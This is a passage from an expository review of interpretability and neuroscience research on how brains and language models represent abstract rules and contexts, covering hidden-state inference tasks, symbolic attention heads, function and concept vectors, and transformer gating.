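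These human and monkey studies are correlational, but Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024) intervened in mice in *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*. One lever gave a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and the levers swapped without warning. Intact mice behaved as if they were inferring which of two contexts they were in. After the researchers destroyed neurons in the ventral hippocampus, the mice's choices fitted this strategy less well and fitted gradual learning about each lever better. In intact mice, a classifier that decoded the context from activity in this region also generalized between types of trial. The lesions show that the region is necessary for normal inference, but they can't show that the geometry itself is necessary, because they removed all of the region's functions.

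### The same task for language models

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, turned the task into text. Each session used four nonsense words and had up to 320 trials, divided into 10 to 16 blocks of 15 to 32 trials. The context switched between blocks. A correct answer earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. The prompt listed the word, response and outcome of each earlier trial, one trial per line, followed by the current word. The model's answer was whichever of "left" and "right" it scored higher as the next token.

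The lines always gave the correct response and its reward, whatever the model had predicted. After a switch, the model therefore read a familiar word next to the opposite response, whereas people saw that their own answer had earned nothing. With only two possible answers, the information is nearly the same, but people also had to work out the right answer.

Zeng and Wang tested 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They also tested four proprietary models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, which their developers have since replaced. The analysis covered 328 sessions with open-weight models, 27 with proprietary models and 41 with humans.

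A session counted as showing inference if accuracy on the second new word after a switch was significantly above chance. This criterion is coarse. With 12 switches, it would require at least 10 correct answers, so a session with 9 correct (75 percent) would count as having no inference.

People inferred the switch more often than the models did. The proprietary models generally inferred it more often than the open-weight ones, which did so in 16.2 percent of sessions. However, Zeng and Wang kept only people with at least 80 percent accuracy overall, which excluded 17 of 58. Someone who relearned each word separately would make four errors in a typical block of 23 or 24 trials, so their accuracy would be about 83 percent at best. The cutoff therefore removed many of the people least likely to show inference. The models only had to perform better than chance just before the switches, which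 is a weaker condition.

In the sessions with inference, accuracy for both people and open-weight models fell to nearly zero at the switch. On the next new word, it rose to more than 90 percent for people and about 80 percent for the models. The sorting guarantees much of this similarity because it selects sessions for high accuracy on that word, which weakens Zeng and Wang's case for a shared computational mechanism. Across all open-weight sessions, accuracy on that word was 45 percent, slightly worse than guessing but much better than if the models had learned separate associations.

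Larger models inferred the switch more often. Across the 11 open-weight models, the share of sessions in which a model inferred the switch had a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of model size.

### Geometry in sessions with and without inference

Zeng and Wang then examined the activations of the open-weight models at two moments in each trial, before the model read the current word and just before it answered. They used only trials with correct answers and left out the first and last layers. The table gives their results for the context, averaged over sessions.

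| Moment | Measure | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the word | Ordinary decoding | 0.895 | 0.921 |
| Before the word | Cross-condition generalization | 0.884 | 0.911 |
| Before the word | Parallelism score | 0.598 | 0.702 |
| Before the answer | Ordinary decoding | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| Before the answer | Cross-condition generalization | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| Before the answer | Parallelism score | 0.468 | 0.549 |

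All three measures were higher in sessions with inference. But even in sessions without inference, the context was readable before the word, so having this information was not enough for a model to use it after a switch.

The generalization scores before the word are also weaker evidence than they seem. Zeng and Wang grouped these activations by the current trial's response and outcome, which depend on a randomly chosen word that the model had not yet read. The conditions left out of training therefore could not differ systematically from the others, so generalization should match ordinary decoding, and it nearly does. Bernardi and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping the activity before each image by the previous trial's conditions. For the language models, the results just before the answer are the meaningful test of generalization.

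The difference at that point was concentrated in the top third of the layers, where ordinary decoding accuracy was 0.701 in sessions without inference and 0.881 in sessions with it, and generalization was 0.155 higher with inference. Zeng and Wang also tested generalization across words by training a classifier for the context on two words and testing it on the other two. In the top third, its accuracy was 0.814 without inference and 0.916 with it. The word's identity could be decoded almost perfectly from the lower layers onward in both kinds of session.

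The context may become clear later than the word simply because it takes more computation, so it would be a mistake to treat this order as a sequence of levels. The model can identify the word from a few tokens, but it has to compare several earlier lines to infer the context. Attention heads must bring those lines together, and sessions in which attention shifted more around a switch tended to have a more regular context geometry, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.44.

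A more serious problem with comparing sessions sorted by success is that Zeng and Wang pooled sessions from models of very different sizes. Large models contributed a disproportionate share of the sessions with inference and also tended to have stronger context representations, so part of the difference in the table could be due to model size. Shuffling the success labels within each model would control for this, but the significance test Zeng and Wang describe shuffles them across all sessions.

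Comparing trials within sessions helps with this problem. In the sessions with inference, the context geometry was weaker on trials that the model got wrong, especially as measured by the parallelism score, and model size can't explain that difference. But many errors occur immediately after a switch, when the researcher's label for the context has changed but the model has not yet received any evidence of the change. Activations that still reflect the old context would then look disorganized. Bernardi and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using only errors made more than five trials after a switch.

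### Training the behavior and training the geometry

Zeng and Wang also carried out two interventions. In the first, they trained the open-weight models on complete task sessions with different nonsense words. They adjusted a small set of added parameters to improve each model's predictions of responses and outcomes. The training excluded the trial immediately after each switch, which nobody could predict.

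The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 76.1 percent, and accuracy on the second new word after a switch rose from 45 to 77 percent. The context geometry also became more regular, although the training did not target it. Averaged over all layers, cross-condition generalization rose from 0.591 to 0.666 and the parallelism score from 0.481 to 0.638. So training on ordinary next-word prediction can produce both inference and an abstract representation of context. But it might produce them separately, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models needed the geometry to make the inference.

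The second intervention reversed the approach. Zeng and Wang stopped rewarding correct predictions and trained only the geometry. They sorted activations into eight conditions by context, response and outcome. For each of these three variables, they calculated four difference vectors, one for each combination of the other two, and penalized the model when these were not parallel. The penalty has roughly this form:

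*L* = Σ over variables of Σ (1 − cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ))

where *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ are two difference vectors for the same variable. For the context, for example, one vector might run from context 1 to context 2 when the answer is left and the reward $25, and another when the answer is right and the reward $5.

This raised the share of sessions with inference to 43.2 percent, 2.7 times the original rate. Accuracy on the second new word rose from 45 to 63 percent. Applying the training to the lower layers alone raised accuracy on that word by about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 17 points for the middle layers and 21 for the higher ones, where the context geometry had differed most between sessions.

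This is the study's best evidence that geometry affects behavior, because the models improved without being trained directly to predict the next response. But it doesn't isolate the role of context. The penalty used each trial's true context, which the model was supposed to infer. It also used the correct response, so it pushed activations for different words with the same correct answer toward a common arrangement. Some of the improvement may have come from teaching the model the answers indirectly. Training with shuffled context labels, or on response and outcome alone, would help separate these explanations.

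Activation patching would give a more direct test. A researcher could copy only the context component of an activation from a session in context 2 into a session in context 1. If the model then reversed its answers to all four words, it would be using a shared representation of the context. If only its answer to "baf" reversed, the apparent context representation would be closer to a collection of separate associations.

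Even a clear result would cover only part of the hierarchy that theories of the prefrontal cortex describe. The task has one hidden variable, so it can reveal at most two levels, the context and the response it helps determine. Testing top-down influence would require intervening on both levels. Testing for a third level would require another condition above the context, as in the hardest of Badre and D'Esposito's four tasks.

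## Attention heads that carry an abstract rule

Zeng and Wang's measurements cover whole layers, so they can't show which components infer the context and which use it. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) traces a simpler kind of rule through individual attention heads, mainly in Llama-3.1 70B, an open-weight model with 80 layers of 64 heads each.

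Their prompts contain two complete examples of a pattern and the beginning of a third. With made-up words, one would look like this:

dax wug dax, fep lin fep, zil mof ?

The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "zil". If the examples had followed ABB ("dax wug wug"), the answer would have been "mof". Yang and colleagues filled the patterns with random tokens and never reused a token across examples in the same prompt, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. The model completed 95 percent of 2,000 prompts correctly.

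ABA amounts to the rule "repeat the first item", and answering "zil" is the act. The model has to infer this rule from two examples, whereas an office assistant would get its rule about medical records from training or written instructions. A model might handle the two kinds of rule differently.

### From words to roles and back

At each position, an attention head computes a query, which it compares with a key from every position up to that point. Each of those positions also has a value, which is the information the head can bring back. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head computes

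weight of position *j* ∝ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ)

output = Σ weightⱼ · *v*ⱼ

The query and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it retrieves. A head can therefore match two words because they are identical but retrieve information unrelated to the words themselves, and Yang and colleagues' account depends on this.

In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example. At the second "dax", the query matches the key of the first "dax", whose value mostly carries the word's position in its example, "first", and little about the word itself. The same happens at the second "fep", so the activations at both positions now contain the same role, A, meaning "same as the first item", though the words are unrelated. In an ABB prompt, they would contain role B, "same as the second item".

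Symbolic induction heads operate in intermediate layers, at the position where the model has to answer. They attend to the last item of each earlier example, retrieve role A both times, and predict A for the missing item. At this stage the activation specifies the answer's role but not which word fills it.

In later layers, retrieval heads use the predicted role as a query. The query matches "zil", the first item of the unfinished example, and the heads copy that word to the output. Programmers call this indirection, because the role works like a pointer to the place where the word is stored. The match requires the model to have already attached role A to "zil". Yang and colleagues assume that the model does this by adding a marker to the activation at the word's position, as earlier research on language models suggested.

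### Changing the role without changing the word

Yang and colleagues tested this account with activation patching in two conditions. One changes the answer's role but keeps the word the same, and the other changes the word but keeps the role.

| What differs | Original run | Run that supplies the activation | Expected answer if the activation holds a role | Expected answer if it holds a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
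| Role | dax wug dax, fep lin fep, zil mof → zil | wug dax dax, lin fep fep, mof zil → zil | mof | zil |
| Word | dax wug dax, fep lin fep, zil mof → zil | dax wug dax, fep lin fep, mof zil → mof | zil | mof |

In the role condition, "zil" is the right answer in both runs, but it is the first item in one and the second in the other. An activation that represents the word "zil" should make no difference, but one that represents "second item" should change the answer to "mof", which is wrong in both runs. In the word condition, both runs follow ABA, so an activation that represents "first item" should make no difference, but one that represents the word "mof" should change the answer.

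One condition would not be enough, because a patch that merely disrupted the original computation might also make "mof", the obvious alternative, more likely. Such a patch should have this effect in both conditions, so a component that responds in only one of them must be carrying something specific.

The effect of a patch is the amount by which it raises the score of "mof" relative to "zil":

*s* = [*f**(mof) − *f**(zil)] − [*f*(mof) − *f*(zil)]

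Here *f* is the raw score the model gives a word before it converts scores into probabilities, and *f** is the score after the patch.

Role patches worked in early layers at the last item of each example and in intermediate layers at the final position. Word patches worked in later layers at the final position. These locations match where the account places the three kinds of head. When Yang and colleagues patched single heads, only a small share of the model's 5,120 heads had a significant effect, and those heads attended to the expected positions. For example, the abstraction heads attended from the third item back to the first in ABA prompts and to the second in ABB prompts.

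They then compared the outputs of these heads across prompts in which the same word had different roles and different words had the same role. A head's outputs should be similar across prompts that share a role if it represents roles, and across prompts that share a word if it represents words. The table shows how well each prediction correlated with the observed similarities.

| Heads | Same role, similar output | Same word, similar output |
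|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The abstraction heads' outputs retain some information about the word, so they are not purely abstract. However, a classifier trained on the outputs of either the abstraction or the induction heads to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98 percent accurate on completely different tokens. Part of the output of both types of head is therefore format-invariant.

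Finally, Yang and colleagues removed heads one at a time, starting with those that had the strongest effects. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for all three kinds of head. When they removed random heads, or the weakest heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to do the same damage. So the model needs these heads for the task. This is good evidence that the rule is separate from the word, but the removal experiment measured only performance on the patterns. A stricter test would check whether a model without its abstraction heads could still copy a word when told which one.

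### Three stages, two levels

The sequence goes from words to roles and back to words, so abstraction rises from the early to the middle layers and then falls in the late ones. This happens partly because language models take in words and produce words, so anything more abstract has to come in between. A researcher who compared only early and middle layers, or only middle and late ones, would draw the wrong conclusion about how abstraction changes with depth.

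The three stages therefore involve only two levels, the role and the word, and the test of ordering needs at least three. The role does determine which word the model produces, but because the retrieval heads come last, influence within a single pass could only run from the role to the word.

The rule is also modestly abstract. ABA and ABB differ only in which of two items to repeat, so role A may be little more than "first position". Yang and colleagues examined this with the longer patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads correlated more strongly with an item's position in its example (0.63 and 0.73) than with the role of the item before it (0.33 and 0.29). The heads seem to rely heavily on tracking positions. This is enough for a rule that works with any words, but such a rule is much less abstract than a principle like respect for privacy.

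### The same heads in other models

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 more models, for a total of 13 from four families. With ten examples in the prompt, every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 model was nearly perfect at the task and had all three kinds of head in the same order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had induction and retrieval heads, but very few abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma 2 has about 2 billion.

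The three stages also appeared in two harder tasks. In one, the model had to change a string of letters according to a rule, such as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "i j k" becomes "i j l". In the other, it had to complete verbal analogies. "Idle" could be the answer as a synonym of "lazy" or as an antonym of "energetic", so the researchers could again change the relation without changing the answer.

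But the models did not use the same heads for every rule. Heads that mattered for ABA and ABB tended to matter for the letter strings too, but the correlations with verbal analogies were lower and sometimes negative. The models seem to use a common strategy that different heads carry out for different relations. The case for a general rule-following level would be stronger if the heads had been the same.

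In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel tracked the three stages in three model families as the number of examples increased. The stages were already working with far fewer examples than the models needed to become accurate, and the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. When Wessel copied activations from prompts with more examples into prompts with fewer, accuracy rose from 17 to 88 percent on prompts with one example and from 1 to 56 percent on prompts with none.

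A prompt without examples doesn't indicate the rule, so the copied activation must have supplied something that the later heads could use. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, a companion version of Wessel's study, reports that patches from the induction stage also work between prompts with no tokens in common. The answer could not have carried over between those prompts, which suggests that the patches carry the rule instead. Wessel got similar results with function vectors, activations that stand for a task, but only when the retrieval stage was intact.

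Much smaller networks can learn the abstraction step, representing a word by its role, without a broad knowledge of language. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, trained small models on sequences built from abstract templates and found that two layers were enough to learn a template and continue it correctly. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) identified three heads in the first layer of a small model that passed the same patching, attention and similarity tests as the abstraction heads in large ones.

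### Do probes find more than two levels?

Patching is laborious, so other researchers have used probes to look for the depth at which a model shifts from representing specific words to representing rules. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B six patterns of four words, such as ABBA. They filled the patterns from two vocabularies that shared no words, so ABBA might appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". Each prompt had two complete examples followed by the first three words of another.

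They trained a rule probe to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it in the other. They trained a separate token probe to identify the last visible word. The rule probe was most accurate in the middle layers, and the token probe was less accurate at about the same depth. Because both probes read the position where the model would answer, their results correspond to Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction stage. The probes could not detect the earlier stage, in which abstraction heads assign roles inside the examples.

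The probes read only what each layer added to the residual stream, so the drop in the token probe's accuracy means that the middle layers added less information about the word. The word may still have been in the stream, and the model would need to keep it somewhere to retrieve it later. The three words of the unfinished example also made the rule probe's task easier, because they narrow the six patterns to two. For instance, an example that begins ABB could follow either ABBA or ABBB. A probe that read only those words could reach 50 percent accuracy, three times chance.

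Zhang and colleagues also removed attention heads, and how much accuracy fell depended on which heads they removed. But they chose the heads by how their output strengths varied together while a model solved school math problems, and they measured the drop in accuracy on the same kind of problem. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the removed heads carry ABBA or any other pattern. The general finding that middle layers are abstract held in five models from three families, although the relevant region began earlier in the smallest model. But the probes compare only two levels of abstraction, rule and word.

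Other probes have found three kinds of information at successive depths in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. Properties of a single item, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two items, such as whether an animal would eat a particular food, were easiest to read in layers 8 to 12, and analogies between two pairs, such as seed is to tree as egg is to chicken, in layers 10 to 15.

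This looks more like an ordered hierarchy, but the levels differ in how many items the network has to combine. An analogy depends on two relations, so a network that works step by step is likely to compute it after them. The layer ranges for relations and analogies also overlap, and the order becomes less clear in larger models. In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both with 80 layers, relations and analogies were readable around layers 12 to 16, then less so, then readable again around layers 25 to 33. Depth also depends on distance in the text. When about a hundred words of filler followed the item, even its simple properties became readable only in later layers.

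None of these probing results involves three levels of rules. They concern properties, such as an apple's edibility, and analogies, such as the one about eggs, rather than instructions. They also don't show whether changing the representation of a relation would change the analogy built on it.

### Transformers that learn to gate

Researchers can test whether attention heads can work like the brain's proposed gates by training a small transformer from scratch on a memory task. They can test this in detail because the network has few components and they control everything it learns.

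An early study of this type examined objects rather than behavior. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, trained three-layer networks to fill in hidden squares on a board. The boards contained objects made of several symbols, and some objects were made of smaller objects. The networks were not given information about which symbols belonged together, but in the intermediate layers, symbols with the same meaning came to have similar activations. Altering those activations changed what the networks filled in. Ferry and colleagues also found qualitative signs that the networks represented parts and wholes. This hierarchy differs from one of behavioral rules, in which higher levels control lower ones.

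Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, used a task neuroscientists designed to study gating. The network must track two memory registers, each holding one symbol. At every step it reads an instruction, a register and a symbol, and must output whether the symbol matches the one in that register. The instruction "store" then puts the new symbol in the register, and "ignore" leaves the register unchanged. In this example, register 0 starts with symbol 4 and register 1 with symbol 3.

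| Step | Input | Correct answer | Register 0 afterward | Register 1 afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store, register 0, symbol 5 | different | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | store, register 1, symbol 3 | same | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | ignore, register 1, symbol 4 | different | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | ignore, register 0, symbol 5 | same | 5 | 3 |

At step 4, the network must skip the two steps about register 1 and compare the new symbol with the one from step 1. Traylor and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer and no feed-forward blocks. They trained it for 60 passes through 100,000 sequences and analyzed a version that answered every test question correctly.

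The first layer gathers each step's instruction, register and symbol at a single position. In the second layer, the keys work like an input gate. Steps marked "store" received 86.8 percent of the attention in that layer, and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4 percent. When the researchers changed only "store" to "ignore" in the key of the relevant step, attention moved away from that step in every case. The key also contains the register, so later steps can find the right entry.

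The queries work like an output gate. Changing only the register in the current query made the network attend to the symbol stored in the other register and compare with that one instead. This also worked every time. No change to the query made the network attend to an "ignore" step, so only stored symbols could affect the answer.

The resemblance to the brain is functional and limited. In Frank and Badre's model, a closed input gate keeps an item out of memory. A transformer still has access to the whole sequence, and its "ignore" key only makes an entry hard to retrieve. Traylor and colleagues also left it to later work to test whether the mechanism handles extra registers or symbols absent from training.

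Not every successful network learns to gate. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more with the same settings but different random starting weights. Five were perfect on the test, and the rest scored between 94 and 99.99 percent. Three of the five perfect networks quickly reached perfect scores on both gating tests, but many of the others failed them, some with scores as low as 49 percent. So a network can answer at least 94 percent of questions correctly without using the mechanism the task seems to require.

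### When gating is hierarchical

Training conditions affect whether a network separates the parts of a task. In *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026) studied networks with attention layers of their own design rather than standard transformers. One cue indicated which feature of a stimulus mattered, such as color or shape, and another indicated which finger to respond with. The researchers trained each network on some combinations of cues and tested it on others.

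With three features and three fingers, there are nine possible tasks. After training on three of them, all the networks got only about a quarter of the answers right on new combinations. After training on six, the plain networks got 49 percent right, and the networks with attention got between 66 and 95 percent. The attention networks also developed one layer sensitive to the feature cue and another sensitive to the finger cue, whereas the plain network kept the two mixed. This fits Rougier and colleagues' finding that training on more tasks produces cleaner and more general representations.

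However, a network may represent the parts of a task separately and still fail to combine them in new ways. In a larger version with 16 tasks, the researchers always trained the networks on eight but varied how those eight shared cues. When a chain of shared cues linked all eight, the attention networks scored between 54 and 88 percent on new combinations. When the tasks fell into unconnected groups, the networks scored between 0 and 65 percent. Yet their sensitivity to the two cues in each layer was almost the same in both cases.

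In these networks, the two cues are on the same level, since neither the feature cue nor the finger cue determines what the other means. The two registers in Traylor and colleagues' task are also on the same level, since the content of one never affects how the network uses the other. Selecting an item from memory involves two nested conditions, because the network must identify the relevant register before it can compare symbols. But the current input specifies the register, so the network never has to use one stored item to choose which other item to retrieve.

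That last step made Frank and Badre's model hierarchical, since the stored color selected which other stored item to release. Yang and colleagues' heads come somewhat closer to this than Traylor and colleagues' network does, because a role the model inferred from earlier examples selects which of two words reaches the output. A direct test would add a third register to Traylor and colleagues' task, and the symbol in it would determine which of the other two registers the network should consult. If researchers then changed only that symbol, a network with hierarchical gating should switch to the other register for its comparison. A fourth register that determined how to interpret the third would add another level, and could show whether the network handles the levels in a regular order.

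## Task representations that cause behavior and those that stay constant

Models can also infer rules about meaning from a few examples. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will usually answer "dirty". Here "give the opposite" is the rule and "dirty" is the act. In 2023 two groups found that they could copy such a rule from one prompt to another as a single vector. The function vectors in Wessel's experiments come from this work. If the vector represents the rule itself, it should be the same whether the question is in English, in French or in multiple-choice form.

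### Copying a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model several examples followed by a dummy word and an arrow, and saved the activation at that arrow from a layer partway through the network. Then they gave the model a new word without any examples and pasted the saved activation in at its arrow. The model kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy it had with examples. Without the pasted activation, accuracy was 10 to 20 percent. The pasted activation could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed letters followed by the next letter of the alphabet, but the activation came from a capitalizing task, the model capitalized the letter 77 percent of the time.

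Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the representation of a task to particular attention heads. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer followed a rule, then replaced one head's output at a time with its average output from intact prompts. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they selected the ten heads whose replacement did most to restore the right answer. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the function vector for the task.

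Adding function vectors to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. For the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only questions the models could answer after seeing ten examples.

A function vector seems to start a computation that later layers complete. It has a strong effect in the early and middle layers but very little in the late ones, where few layers remain to compute the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a simpler version, the average activation with examples minus the average without. Even vectors that produced more than 90 percent accuracy corresponded to incoherent sets of tokens in the model's vocabulary. This is good evidence that the rule is separate from the behavior it causes.

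Todd and colleagues also tried their function vectors in other layouts and in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with an antonym 55 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent without it. In all these tests, the model had to produce the word rather than choose from labeled options. Later researchers still often treated function vectors as representations of the relation itself.

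### Two rankings of the same attention heads

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether function vectors stay the same when the prompt format changes. The seven relations tested were antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English, which the model answered with a letter in brackets. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

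They ranked every attention head in two ways. The first ranking used Todd and colleagues' measure:

causal effect = P(right answer, broken prompt with the head restored) − P(right answer, broken prompt)

A broken prompt might pair "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small" before asking about "clean". If restoring one head raises the probability of "dirty" from 5 to 20 percent, that head's effect on this prompt is 0.15. The researchers averaged each head's effects over all relations and formats, then built the function vectors from the heads with the highest averages.

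The second ranking used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, the researchers calculated how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, which is about 550,000 pairs. They then labeled each pair 1 if both prompts showed the same relation and 0 if they did not, ignoring format:

consistency = rank correlation between (similarity of the head's outputs) and (same relation, 1 or 0)

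A head scores well if its output for an English antonym question is closer to its output for a multiple-choice antonym question than to its output for an English synonym question. A concept vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs.

If the most format-invariant representation also caused behavior, the two rankings should have many top heads in common. The table shows how many they shared.

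| Model | Shared among top 5 | Shared among top 20 | Shared among top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The top heads in the two groups are clearly different, but the groups overlap more than random sets would. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 100 heads of each group have six in common, while two random sets of 100 would share about two. In the smaller models, the top 100 overlap considerably.

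In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped by question format, while concept vectors grouped mainly by relation. Function vectors within a format were nearly identical whatever the relation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but those for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice questions were almost at right angles. They still grouped by format when the multiple-choice answer was a word instead of a letter, so the type of answer doesn't explain the grouping. Concept vectors also retained some information about format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a format.

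Both kinds of head were in similar layers, so this experiment gives no evidence that the more abstract representation comes first and passes its result to the more specific one.

### The opposite of "salty"

To see what each vector does, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts with two competing rules. Each prompt gave three examples of one relation, then two of English-to-French translation, and then a new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49 percent probability to the beginning of the French word "salé" and 2 percent to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors taken from each of the three formats. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

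| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), which begin French words for "sweet" | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model begin a multiple-choice answer, even though the prompt had no options. The concept vector promoted the English antonym every time.

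This example slightly favors the concept vectors, because the researchers tested on antonyms to choose each model's number of heads and steering strength, and picked the settings that worked best across all formats. But the general pattern held for other relations. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when they came from the same format as the test prompt, and often lost it when they came from a different format. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

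Another test used Spanish prompts that mixed antonyms with translation into English. Antonym concept vectors taken from English prompts made the models more likely to give the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vector influenced which relation the model used, and the prompt determined the language. A higher level of control should likewise favor a rule without fixing every detail of the act.

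### Which representation drives behavior?

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models form abstract representations of relations but rely mainly on more format-specific ones to perform tasks. If an office assistant's medical rule worked the same way, the assistant might have one representation of the rule that stayed constant across emails, spreadsheets and forms, while other representations, each tied to one format, were the main cause of its refusals.

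Their earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), supports this conclusion. It found that a model could form the right concept vector and still give the wrong answer, so a model whose activations represent a value such as privacy may not act on it. When they added vectors to prompts without examples, function vectors produced the right answer 58 percent of the time in Llama 3.1 70B, and concept vectors only 2 percent. Concept vectors can therefore strengthen a rule that is already in the prompt but can rarely introduce one.

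A model can also do well when researchers find no such representation. Llama 3.1 70B was 98 percent accurate at naming the next or previous item in familiar lists, such as weekdays. Yet no attention head represented "next" or "previous" consistently across formats. The best score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations such as antonymy. This may limit how far the skill generalizes. On letter puzzles that depend on "next", accuracy fell from 35 percent with the normal alphabet to zero with a heavily scrambled one. But the 2025 study looked only for linear representations, so the model may represent these concepts in another form.

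The causal ranking has its own bias because it measures how well a head restores a rule that the researchers have removed from the prompt. A head that only strengthens an existing rule would score close to zero, even if it mattered in ordinary use. The method also restores one head at a time, so it can miss heads that work only as a group.

Patching within a single format may favor format-specific heads, so Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into broken prompts in another, for all six combinations in Llama 3.1 70B. Between one and four of the top five heads were function-vector heads, and none were concept-vector heads. The two combinations with a multiple-choice receiving prompt provide little evidence, because the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by only one or two percentage points. In the other four, the increase was between 12 and 41 points.

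These results confirm that the function-vector heads matter most, but also make them look less format-specific. A head's output from multiple-choice prompts could restore the task in an open-ended English prompt, although the function vectors for these formats are nearly at right angles. This is possible because cosine similarity compares whole vectors. Suppose the antonym vector is (10, 0, 1) in one format and (0, 10, 1) in another. Their cosine similarity is only 1/101, or about 0.01, but they share the same third number. If that number represents "antonym", any later component that uses only that number will respond to both vectors in the same way. The large second number could promote the opening bracket.

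Nadaf's data show that similarity between vectors poorly predicts what they do. Across 4,032 pairs of prompt templates in six models, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percent of the variation in transfer after accounting for the task. None of the templates was multiple-choice, so the study doesn't directly test the largest difference that Opiełka and colleagues found. But it does suggest that vectors being at right angles is, on its own, weak evidence that a model has separate representations of a rule.

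The consistency ranking has the same weakness, because it also compares whole outputs. A head that represented "antonym" in a small, constant part of its output would rank low if the rest varied with format. Heads also rank higher if they represent all seven relations. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking could miss a head that consistently represents only one, and such a head might well affect behavior.

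A small part of an activation can be enough to carry a relation. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) broke the relations in prompts about facts, then patched 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3-8B's residual stream. This restored 78.8 percent of the lost accuracy, while patching all the other dimensions restored none. When they swapped in the part that carries a different relation, the model's answers followed that relation instead. These results do not show that the same part carries a relation in every question format, and patches of this kind can create the false mechanisms that Sutter and colleagues warned about.

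The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one Opiełka and colleagues draw. The heads with the most consistent outputs differ from those that contribute most to performance, but the heads that contribute most may still contain an abstract representation of the relation, mixed with information about format. The same heads can also both cause behavior and stay constant, as Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction heads did, although that experiment changed the words and kept the layout the same. A better test would remove the concept-vector heads during ordinary tasks. A drop in performance would show that the model needs them. Otherwise, they might be a backup, one of two explanations Opiełka and colleagues consider. The other is that concept-vector heads detect the relation and function-vector heads carry it out.

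### Rules that come and go within a prompt

Theories of the prefrontal cortex usually assume that the brain keeps a rule active throughout a task, as Rougier and colleagues' network did.

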